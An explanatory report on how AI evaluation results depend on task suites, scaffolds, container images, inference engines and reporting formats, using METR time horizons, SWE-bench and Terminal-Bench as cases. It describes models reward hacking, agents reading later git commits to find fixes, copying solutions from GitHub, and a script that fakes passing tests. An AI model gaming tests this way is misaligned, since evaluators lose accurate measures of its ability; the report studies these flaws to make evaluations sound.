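The result in question is the 50% time horizon, a measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it. It does not measure how long the model itself works. METR has each model attempt a large set of tasks several times, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

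p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one.

### From version 1 to version 1.1

Version 1 of the test had 170 tasks and version 1.1 has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53. It generally edited or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring code had errors, or a model could easily "reward-hack" it (get credit without doing the intended work). The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have times from human testers, and the rest have estimates.

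If all the edited tasks came from the old suite, only 102 of the 228 tasks are unchanged. For 13 of the edited tasks, only the human time changed, so an evaluator could keep the models' old attempts and refit the curve. The other 40 edited tasks have new definitions, which usually require new attempts.

At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to UK AISI's Inspect. The table gives the time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

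| Model | Change | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

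Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. The exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval.

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress now looks faster. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubles every 131 days under version 1.1, compared with 165 days under version 1. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 under version 1 and 59 times under version 1.1. Dividing GPT-5's version 1.1 figure by GPT-4 1106's version 1 figure would give 25, which matches neither version's ratio.

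### Running the old tasks on both systems

These shifts could come from the tasks, the infrastructure or chance. To separate these causes, METR compared five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. It also ran three of the models on the new tasks under both systems. All figures are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
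|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | – | – |

The heavily overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether the infrastructure matters, because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both systems ran the same tasks. METR therefore also compared each model's success rates task by task with a paired t-test. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR considers this reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

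Under Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% and GPT-4o's fell by nearly the same proportion, but only GPT-4o's difference was significant. One possible reason is that a few extra successes on long tasks can move the fitted curve a lot while barely changing the average success rate. METR also looked for individual tasks that favored one system. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but only three tasks showed a significant difference, a number that chance alone could produce.

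The results for o3 suggest that the two causes may not be fully separable. Moving to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The total change from 94 to 119 minutes can therefore be split in two ways:

- Infrastructure first: 94 × 0.83 × 1.53 = 119
- Tasks first: 94 × 1.23 × 1.03 = 119

The new tasks raised the estimate by 53% in the first calculation and 23% in the second. In both, they contributed more than the infrastructure, which fits METR's conclusion that the shifts came mainly from the tasks and random noise. METR's main results list 121 minutes for o3 under version 1.1 instead of 119, and 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 57. METR does not explain these differences in its announcement.

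GPT-5, which had the largest increase (55%), was not among the five models, so this comparison does not show how much of that increase came from the move to Inspect. According to a footnote, METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview with the new tasks on Vivaria before OpenAI retired them, which means the version 1.1 estimates do not all come from one system. GPT-4-32k-0314 is probably the model listed as GPT-4 0314. If so, the move to Inspect cannot explain its 35% fall.

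Moving to Inspect changed several things at once, so it is unclear from the comparison whether GPT-4o did worse because of the system prompt, the wording of the tools or the handling of errors. METR writes only that Vivaria's scaffold got slightly stronger performance "for some reason". The announcement does not give the dates of the runs. If the Vivaria runs were much older, a change by the model's provider could also have contributed.

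### The 19 models without new estimates

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had version 1 results. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold that lets a model call tools. Others were far behind the best models when they came out, so new estimates were unlikely to affect the trend.

To draw a trend line back to 2019, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The resulting line has a doubling time of about 196 days, the same as under version 1. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both lines use the same three early points.

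Old records can partly make up for missing reruns. METR has published data for both versions, so someone could recompute the horizons of the other 19 models using only the 102 unchanged tasks. Comparing these with newer models' horizons on the same tasks would remove the effect of the new tasks, but not that of the new infrastructure.

### A mistake in the curve fitting

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis code, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The code was supposed to choose the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also applied a penalty that grew with β² (regularization), which made every curve too flat.

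A simplified example shows why a flatter curve gives a strong model a longer horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. For the same attempts, the curve reaches 50% at eight hours if β is 1 and at about 9.3 hours if β is 0.9.

In PROV's terms, the correction changed only the last activity, aggregation. A record of the model, tasks, scaffold and answers would have been identical before and after it. METR's page of latest estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also kept the version label 1.1. A reader needs the commit of the analysis code, or at least the date of the estimate, to tell which calculation produced the estimate.

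Legitimate choices in the analysis can change an estimate even more than this mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. When METR tried counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to nine hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

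A horizon estimate also depends on people's decisions about individual runs. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first gave a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about six hours. A record should therefore list the runs that reviewers rescored and explain why they did so.

Outside researchers have also reanalyzed the time horizons without running the models again. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. GPT-4 1106's fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes is within this range, so it may reflect only a small change in the model's success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting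 for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

### The current version

As of its May 8, 2026 update, METR's page listed 1.1 as the current version and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The strongest models had quickly become too capable for the suite, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described as nearly saturated.

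The same page has a log of new models and corrections, but part of its text was out of date. An FAQ answer gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, close to the version 1 estimate of 138 minutes, but the January estimate under version 1.1 was 214 minutes. If that answer had linked to a particular estimate, a program could have flagged the sentence when the estimate changed.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Anyone comparing a time horizon from this update with an earlier one again has to check which tasks each is based on.

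### Scaffolds on CocoaBench and CORE-Bench Hard

METR's infrastructure change had modest effects on most models, but other scaffold comparisons show larger ones. Batzner and colleagues collected results from CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, and CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research.

| Test | Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
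| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $111 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342 |
| CocoaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 34.0% | $301 |
| CocoaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 25.5% | $195 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
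| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

On CORE-Bench Hard, which model scores higher depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.1 leads with CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 leads by a wide margin with Claude Code. Every score is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that the test has 45 tasks. If each agent attempted every task once, the 35.6-point gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.5 is about 3.7 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The 8.9-point gap for Opus 4.1 is less than one standard error, so that model may do equally well with either scaffold.

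The CocoaBench evidence is weaker. The costs imply roughly 150 tasks, so each 8.5-point gap is about one and a half standard errors. Two scaffolds can also behave quite differently and still produce the same score. With GPT-5.4, Codex and OpenClaw had the same accuracy, but OpenClaw cost about 50% more and averaged 502 seconds per task, compared with 378 for Codex.

### What a scaffold record needs

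"METR's tasks on Inspect" could describe several different setups, because the name of the infrastructure does not identify the scaffold. Before a full evaluation, METR tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks and chooses a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. It also makes adjustments to prevent spurious failures.

Suppose an evaluator turns the test of 2,000 harmful requests into an agent test by giving the model a command line. A record of the scaffold could look like this, with invented values:

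```
scaffold:
  name: request-agent
  commit: 4be17d2
  system_prompt: {file: system.txt, hash: (digest)}
  tools:
    - name: run_command
      description: Run a command and return its output.
      schema: {command: string, timeout_seconds: integer}
  context: {summarize_at_tokens: 150000, summarizer: lab/model-1}
  retries: {failed_tool_call: 3, failed_request: 0}
  limits: {tokens: 1000000, minutes: 60}
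```

The evaluator should save the full system prompt as the model received it, as well as the commit that identifies the code. Two runs from the same commit can have different prompts because a scaffold may assemble the prompt when it starts, for example by inserting the date or instructions from a file in the working folder.

Tool definitions need the same care because the model reads them too. Each has a name, a description and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types. If someone adds "Never use this tool for anything illegal" to the description of run_command, the model may refuse more requests. The system prompt, the tool's name and the program behind it would not change, so a record of only those would not show the difference.

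Context handling is what the scaffold does when the conversation becomes too long for the model. It might delete the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces them with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cybersecurity tasks with compaction. The record should state when compaction starts, which model writes the summary, and what instructions that model gets.

Retry rules should distinguish a failed tool call from a failed attempt at the whole task. Repeating a command after a network error may do little more than remove noise, but restarting the whole task after a wrong answer gives the agent another chance. If an agent completes a task half the time and attempts are independent, allowing one restart after a failure raises its chance of success to 75%. METR often restarts runs because its infrastructure breaks, so the reason for each restart matters as well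 as the number of restarts.

Limits on tokens and time can also affect the score. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so more tokens might have raised it further. The Inspect framework logs token and time limits by default. Processor and memory limits on the agent's container are part of the environment.

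A separate hash for each part of the scaffold makes a change easier to interpret, since a new commit could contain a corrected comment or a rewritten prompt. If the hashes of the system prompt and tool definitions still match, the evaluator can look for the change in the code that handles context or retries. A team could also give its scaffold a version number that increases whenever results may no longer be comparable, as Inspect Evals does for tasks, and use the hashes to check that nobody forgot to update it.

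### When the scaffold is a product

With a commercial coding agent, the evaluator may not control any of these parts. A company can change the system prompt, rename a tool or start compaction earlier in a new release and still call the product "Claude Code". If the installed copy updates itself, the first 800 requests in a run might go through one release and the remaining 1,200 through another. Like the image tag "latest", the product name can refer to different releases over time, so the record needs at least the exact version.

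The tables from Batzner and colleagues list "Claude Code" without a version. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 months apart, so if the evaluators tested each model soon after its release, they probably used different versions of Claude Code. Part of the rise from 42.2% to 77.8% could then come from improvements to Claude Code. If the tables included the versions, a reader could at least check whether they differed.

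Batzner and colleagues also describe a hypothetical dispute over a leaderboard result. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used a deprecated version of the harness and that the current version gives lower scores. The maintainers would keep the old record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a result with the current version. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

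An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by turning off automatic updates and installing one fixed version in the environment image. Logging the version at the start of every sample would reveal an update that happened anyway. If the company does not publish the source code, a hash of the installed package can take the place of a commit. Neither the version nor the hash covers instructions or settings that the product downloads when it starts, so the evaluator should also save the prompts and tool definitions the product sends, where they are visible.

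When an update is unavoidable, the evaluator can run several models on the same tasks with both the old and new versions, as METR did. The best time for these runs is before the switch, because they require the old version and the old models to be available.

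## Environment images and serving software in coding-agent tests

Installing a coding agent in an environment image fixes the agent's version. The image also contains the code the agent works on, the libraries that code needs and sometimes, by accident, the answer to the task. The score also depends on the computer that runs the image and the software that serves the model.

### How a coding task runs in a container

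SWE-bench consists of 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each task, the model has to change the project's code to fix the issue. The tasks need different libraries, so each has its own image, which contains the project as it was just before its developers fixed the issue. The harness starts a container, a running copy of the image isolated from the rest of the computer. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is similar. According to Epoch AI, each of its tasks is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script.

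Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe the parts of a task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. One attempt goes roughly like this:

1. The harness starts a container from the task's image.
2. The agent reads the instruction, explores the code and edits files.
3. The harness adds hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix.
4. It runs the tests that the fix should repair, along with others that should still pass.
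5. A parser reads the output and decides whether the agent solved the task.

The original harness did all of this in one container, so the agent could alter the software that later graded it. Dan and colleagues got full credit with a script that fixes nothing and replaces the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Their revised harness saves the agent's edits, applies them to a fresh copy of the image and runs the tests there. The same image and answer can therefore get different scores depending on where grading happens, so the grading container is a dependency too.

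### Tags, digests and rebuilt images

An image's owner can change which image a tag refers to by uploading a new one under the same tag to the registry, the service that stores images. A digest always refers to the same image because it is computed from the image's contents. In 2025 Epoch AI offered public images for nearly all SWE-bench tasks, each tagged only "latest", so evaluators who used them had to look up the digests to record exactly which images a run received.

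Keeping the recipe for an image is not the same as keeping the image. A short recipe might be:

```
FROM python:3.9
RUN pip install pytest pandas==2.0.3
COPY project /testbed
```

The first line names a tag, which may point to a newer build next year. The second line installs whatever version of pytest is current on the day of the build. It specifies a version for pandas but not for NumPy, which pandas needs, so the installer chooses the NumPy version too. Listing an exact version for every package removes most of this variation. Even then, a rebuilt image usually has a new digest because its files have new timestamps, so a mismatch does not prove that the software differs.

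Keeping a copy of the image is safest, because a registry's owner can delete the one stored there. Copies need not take much space. Epoch AI fit the images for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into 30 GiB by storing shared parts only once.

A pinned image can still behave differently later if the task uses the internet. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that nine of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 depended on outside resources that later changed, even though the images were pinned. Version 2.1 repaired these and 19 other tasks, some of which had too little memory or time, or instructions that did not match their tests. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but left their ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Comparisons within one version were therefore fairly safe, but a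 higher score on 2.1 than on 2.0 could be due to the repaired tasks rather than a better agent.

### Fixes in the repository's history

A Git repository normally contains every past version of a project. To prepare a SWE-bench task, the image builder downloads the repository and checks out the commit from just before the fix. Unless the builder also deletes the later commits, they stay in the container. An agent can then list them with "git log --all" and display the fix with another command. Blocking internet access does not prevent this, because the history is already on the disk.

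Jacob Kahn described this loophole in a 2025 issue on SWE-bench's GitHub page, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then searched its own SWE-bench Verified logs, which covered one attempt per model at each of 498 tasks. It found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, but never the fix for the issue it was working on. CAISI used language models to search the transcripts and people to check the results, so it may have missed cases.

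*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, explains how to close the loophole:

1. Delete every branch and tag that leads to the later commits.
2. Remove the link to the online copy of the repository.
3. Run Git's cleanup command, which erases commits that nothing points to any more.

The third step matters because deleting a branch removes only the pointer to its commits, which can remain on the disk. SWE-bench Verified's images now come with the later history removed.

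The problem lasted longer in related tests. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the image-building code for SWE-bench Multilingual had removed later history from the Python projects but not from those in other languages. Eight models attempted all 300 tasks before and after the remaining later history was removed. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. A two-point drop could be chance, but no model's score rose, and the probability of that would be about 1 in 256 if the cleanup had made no difference and ties were rare.

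SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared its public containers with cleaned ones with the same project files. When the system prompt told the model to inspect the Git history, the public containers raised Qwen3.6 27B's score by 17.13% and Qwen3-Coder Next's by 21.12%. The effect was smaller without that instruction, which evaluators do not normally give.

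The project's name, the commit the agent started from and a hash of the visible files are the same whether or not the container includes the project's later history. The image digest differs if the maintainers removed that history before publishing the image, but some evaluators remove it afterwards. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its harness deletes the later history each time it starts a container, which leaves the digest unchanged. A record therefore also needs the commit of the setup code or a hash of the setup script.

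Saved transcripts help when someone discovers a flaw that no field in the record covers. CAISI notes that SWE-bench hosts the logs of leaderboard submissions, so people could check which agents had looked at later commits. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running the test with internet access while others had not. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting.

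Internet access gives a model another way to obtain the same fixes. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Counting every copied answer as a failure would therefore have underestimated the model.

### Processor and memory limits

Two evaluators can use the same image and still give the agent different amounts of computing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

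Container software lets users set a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum above which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended a single amount for each task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting provider allowed such spikes.

Anthropic ran the test with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap at all. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a cap. The success rate changed only within the noise up to three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

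Beyond that point, the extra resources made the test easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost four, so avoided crashes could account for less than half of the gain. On one task, for example, some models first install several large data-science libraries. With tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the model writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The total gap between the strictest and most generous settings was six points (p < 0.01).

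The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the effect go in the same direction for several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under three points unless the setups are documented and matched.

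Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both guaranteed and maximum resources, with the two far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources this way and gave every task an eight-hour time limit.

For an agent version of the 2,000 harmful requests, the environment part of the record could look like this, with invented values:

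```
environment:
  image: request-env@sha256:(digest)
  setup_script: (hash)
  network: model endpoint only
  cpu_cores: {guaranteed: 2, maximum: 6}
  memory_gb: {guaranteed: 4, maximum: 12}
  time_limit_minutes: 60
```

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown what evaluators should do with old results. In a version x.y.z, a new x means that they have to rerun the agents, for example because the resources or instructions changed. A new y means that they can regrade stored attempts, and a new z means that they can keep the old results. Earlier releases do not fit this scheme. For example, version 2.1 changed tasks and resources, which would now require a new x.

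Pinning a previously unpinned dependency counts as a z change. That is reasonable if the pinned version behaves like the one earlier runs used, but an evaluator can check this only if the records of those runs include the version they used.

### Why temperature zero can give different answers

The container usually sends its requests to a model on another machine, where a program called an inference engine loads the weights and generates the text. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest score. This removes deliberate randomness, but the scores can still vary slightly.

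The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A model adds vast numbers of such terms for every token.

Serving engines process several requests together in a batch for speed. Batch size can affect how the graphics processor divides up sums and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers, which can slightly change the results. The model usually still picks the same token, but if two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and everything after that token may differ. On a company's public service, the other requests in a batch may come from strangers, so an evaluator can't control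 or record them.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, alone and in four kinds of batch. The answer diverged from the one the model gave alone at the 58th token in a batch of eight identical prompts, but matched it in the other three kinds of batch. When Verma repeated the experiment five times, Qwen3-8B gave only one answer, while gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8 different ones. The experiment shows that batching can change an answer, but it does not reliably show how often. Verma did not record the scores of the competing tokens, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that they were nearly tied in this case.

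Other parts of the engine had larger effects on the text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Verma compared two attention backends (alternative programs for the same step of the model's calculation). He also ran the engine with prefix caching on and off. Prefix caching saves the engine's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way.

| Change | Model | Answers with different text | Change in accuracy, in points |
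|---|---|---|---|
| Attention backend | Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | +2.3 |
| Prefix caching | Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.1 |
| Prefix caching | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.9 |
| Prefix caching | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.0 |

Rerunning Qwen3-8B with the same backend changed only 0.86% of the answers, so switching backends caused nearly all of the difference in its row. The 2.3 points amount to six of 256 problems, too few to show that one backend is better.

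Individual results changed more than the small changes in accuracy suggest. With caching on, Qwen3-8B went from right to wrong on 1.5% of the problems and from wrong to right on about 1.4%. These changes nearly cancel in an average, but they may not in a test where almost every result is the same. If ten of the 2,000 replies changed from refusal to compliance and none changed back, a score of 1.0% would become 1.5%.

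Replacing the whole engine can affect results more. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues, who ran identical weights on five engines. One model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.60 points, and the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from different default settings, which an evaluator can correct, and the rest came from numerical differences. The record of a test of harmful requests therefore needs to include the engine's name, version and settings.

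Numerical precision and hardware also belong in the record. Storing weights or intermediate results with fewer digits makes rounding coarser, and a different type of graphics processor may run different low-level programs for the same calculation.

Small differences can grow when the model acts as an agent, because a changed word in one command produces different output, which the model reads before choosing its next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two scaffolds. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points, or more than seven of the 500 tasks. A published improvement of two points from one run per agent may be only random variation.

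A run reported as "temperature 0" may not have used that setting. SWE-bench's leaderboard for a single minimal scaffold sets the temperature to zero only for models that support the parameter. The record should give the value the harness sent for each model, or state that it sent none.

The output limit can affect a score far more than temperature does. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, and the engine cut off 59.2% of its answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%, and the engine cut off 0.2%. Recording the share of answers that reached the limit lets readers see whether the limit lowered the score.

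### Manifests and replay bundles

Verma distinguishes two kinds of record. A manifest describes the run and links to its results so that others can audit the run and repeat the test under the intended conditions. A replay bundle also contains what someone would need to make the best possible attempt at reproducing exactly the same text.

| | Manifest | Replay bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Fixed revisions and hashes | The same, plus the complete prompts |
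| Software | Image digest, engine version, driver, precision, attention backend | The same, plus the environment image itself |
| Execution | Settings for batching, caching and sampling | The same, plus the order of requests, the actual batches, the cache's contents and the state of the random number generators |
| Results | Scoring rules and hashes of the outputs | The same, plus the outputs |

For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the bundle should also include routing traces that list the parts used. Verma warns that even a complete bundle does not guarantee identical text, since some operations can give different results on the same machine. Evaluators who reach a model through a company's interface cannot assemble a full bundle because they do not see the batches or the cache.

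Verma also proposes an automatic check that fails a run if any required manifest field is missing, a revision is mutable (such as the branch "main"), a recorded hash does not lead to a file, or the scorer's version is absent. The check can cover names and revisions before the first request, when a failure wastes no work, but it has to cover output hashes after the run.

For the 2,000 requests, the rule would reject both an image tagged "latest" and the judge name "judge-latest". If the judge's provider offers no fixed ID, the rule would reject every run, so the team would need a written exception. The exception could, for instance, allow an alias when the record also contains the served name and the date of each call.

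A check for missing fields can pass a useless value. Verma's example manifest lists the version of PyTorch, the library that runs many models, as "2.x", which covers years of releases. The check should therefore also test the form of each value. Verma presents the rule as good practice but reports no trial of it, so it is unknown how many bad runs it would catch.

### What the controls cost

Writing down a version, a digest or a setting takes almost no computing time. Forcing the engine to behave the same way every time can be expensive. Verma measured two such controls:

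- **Eager execution** makes the engine launch each operation separately instead of replaying a prepared sequence. In one Qwen3-8B benchmark, it reduced throughput by 38%, so a ten-hour run would take about 16 hours.
- **Turning off prefix caching** made no difference when identical prompts were already in one batch. When 40 queries shared a beginning of about 3,000 tokens, each took 5.4 to 8.3 times as long without the cache.

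The second overhead is likely to be high for coding agents, which send the whole conversation with every step. Verma did not measure the overhead of fixed expert routing or of batch-invariant operations, which are designed to give the same result at any batch size.

Whether identical tokens are worth the extra computing time depends on the purpose of the run. An engineer looking for the change that broke a model may need them, but someone comparing two agents' scores usually does not. The second person can leave caching and batching on, record their settings, and use the saved computing time for repeated runs.

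## What published language model results leave out

Most published scores come without the temperature or software version used, though recording these takes almost no effort. Two projects measured this gap in 2026. Every Eval Ever is the database from Batzner and colleagues, and Evaluation Cards is a website that marks the details each result leaves out. Both come from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people that describes its aims in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Evaluation Cards takes its data on runs from Every Eval Ever, so its figures do not independently confirm those of the database.

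### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

In May 2026, Every Eval Ever held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Some came from the logs of harnesses such as Inspect, but contributors copied most of them from papers and leaderboards. For the test of 2,000 harmful requests, the core of a record could look like this, with invented values:

```
source_metadata: {source_type: evaluation_run, evaluator_relationship: third_party}
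eval_library: {name: inspect_ai, version: (version)}
model_info: {id: lab/model-1, inference_platform: lab}
evaluation_results:
  - evaluation_name: harmful_requests
    metric_config: {metric_name: compliance_rate, lower_is_better: true}
    score_details: {score: 0.01}
    generation_config: {temperature: 0.7, max_tokens: 1000}
```

The source type "evaluation_run" means the record comes from the run itself. A score copied from a paper or leaderboard would have the source type "documentation". The entry "lower_is_better" is needed because 0.01 is a good score here but a terrible one on a coding test. The format also has fields for the prompt template, the judge model and its prompt, and an agent's tools and limits. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores.

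Few of these fields are mandatory. If a paper gives a score without a temperature, the database accepts the record and omits the field. A stricter database would have to reject most existing results, and producing them again would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $4,140 with a very cheap model and no judge, and $368,000 with an expensive model and a judge.

Accepting partial records leaves more work for users. Suppose someone submits a third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness. The checking program warns that the field is missing but accepts the record, and an analyst who wants to compare harnesses has to filter it out.

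Every run gets a random ID. AuditKIT instead computes a fingerprint from the settings, so two runs with the same known settings would share one. When most settings are unknown, two such runs may well have differed in the others, and random IDs keep them distinct.

Nobody edits a record after the maintainers accept it. To fix a mistake, a contributor submits a new record, and the old and new records link to each other, much like a revision in PROV. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a reason, so anyone can still check an analysis that used it. Batzner and colleagues present these rules as a proposal because nobody had yet disputed a record.

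### Averages by format and by row

The results came in 31 different formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format's results included a field, then averaged over the formats:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source address or dataset repository | 96% |
| Metric ID | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Serving platform | 27% |
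| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

Counting individual results gives a much lower figure for the serving platform. Of 229,572 rows in the database, 2,383 (1%) name the platform, 42,260 list it as unknown, and 184,929 lack the field.

The two averages weight the data differently. If format i has nᵢ rows and fills in a field at rate rᵢ, then

row average = (n₁r₁ + … + n₃₁r₃₁) / (n₁ + … + n₃₁)

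format average = (r₁ + … + r₃₁) / 31

Suppose one format has 970 rows and three others have ten rows each. If one of the small formats always names the platform and the others never do, the row average is 10/1,000, or 1%, and the format average is 1/4, or 25%. In the real database, AlphaXiv, a website built around research papers, supplied 71% of the rows but has only 3% of the weight in the format average if it counts as one format.

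A row average describes a randomly chosen result in the database, so it depends heavily on which sources contributors copied in bulk. A format average comes closer to describing a typical source, but it gives a leaderboard with a handful of results as much weight as one with thousands.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the platform appears 2% of the time and temperature less than 25% of the time. Comparing these figures is misleading because the 2% is averaged over rows and the 25% over formats. A reader would conclude that temperature is reported far more often than the platform, although the platform is slightly ahead when both are averaged over formats. IBM Research also attributes these omissions to model providers, but many of the rows come from other people's papers and leaderboards.

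### Two perplexities for one model

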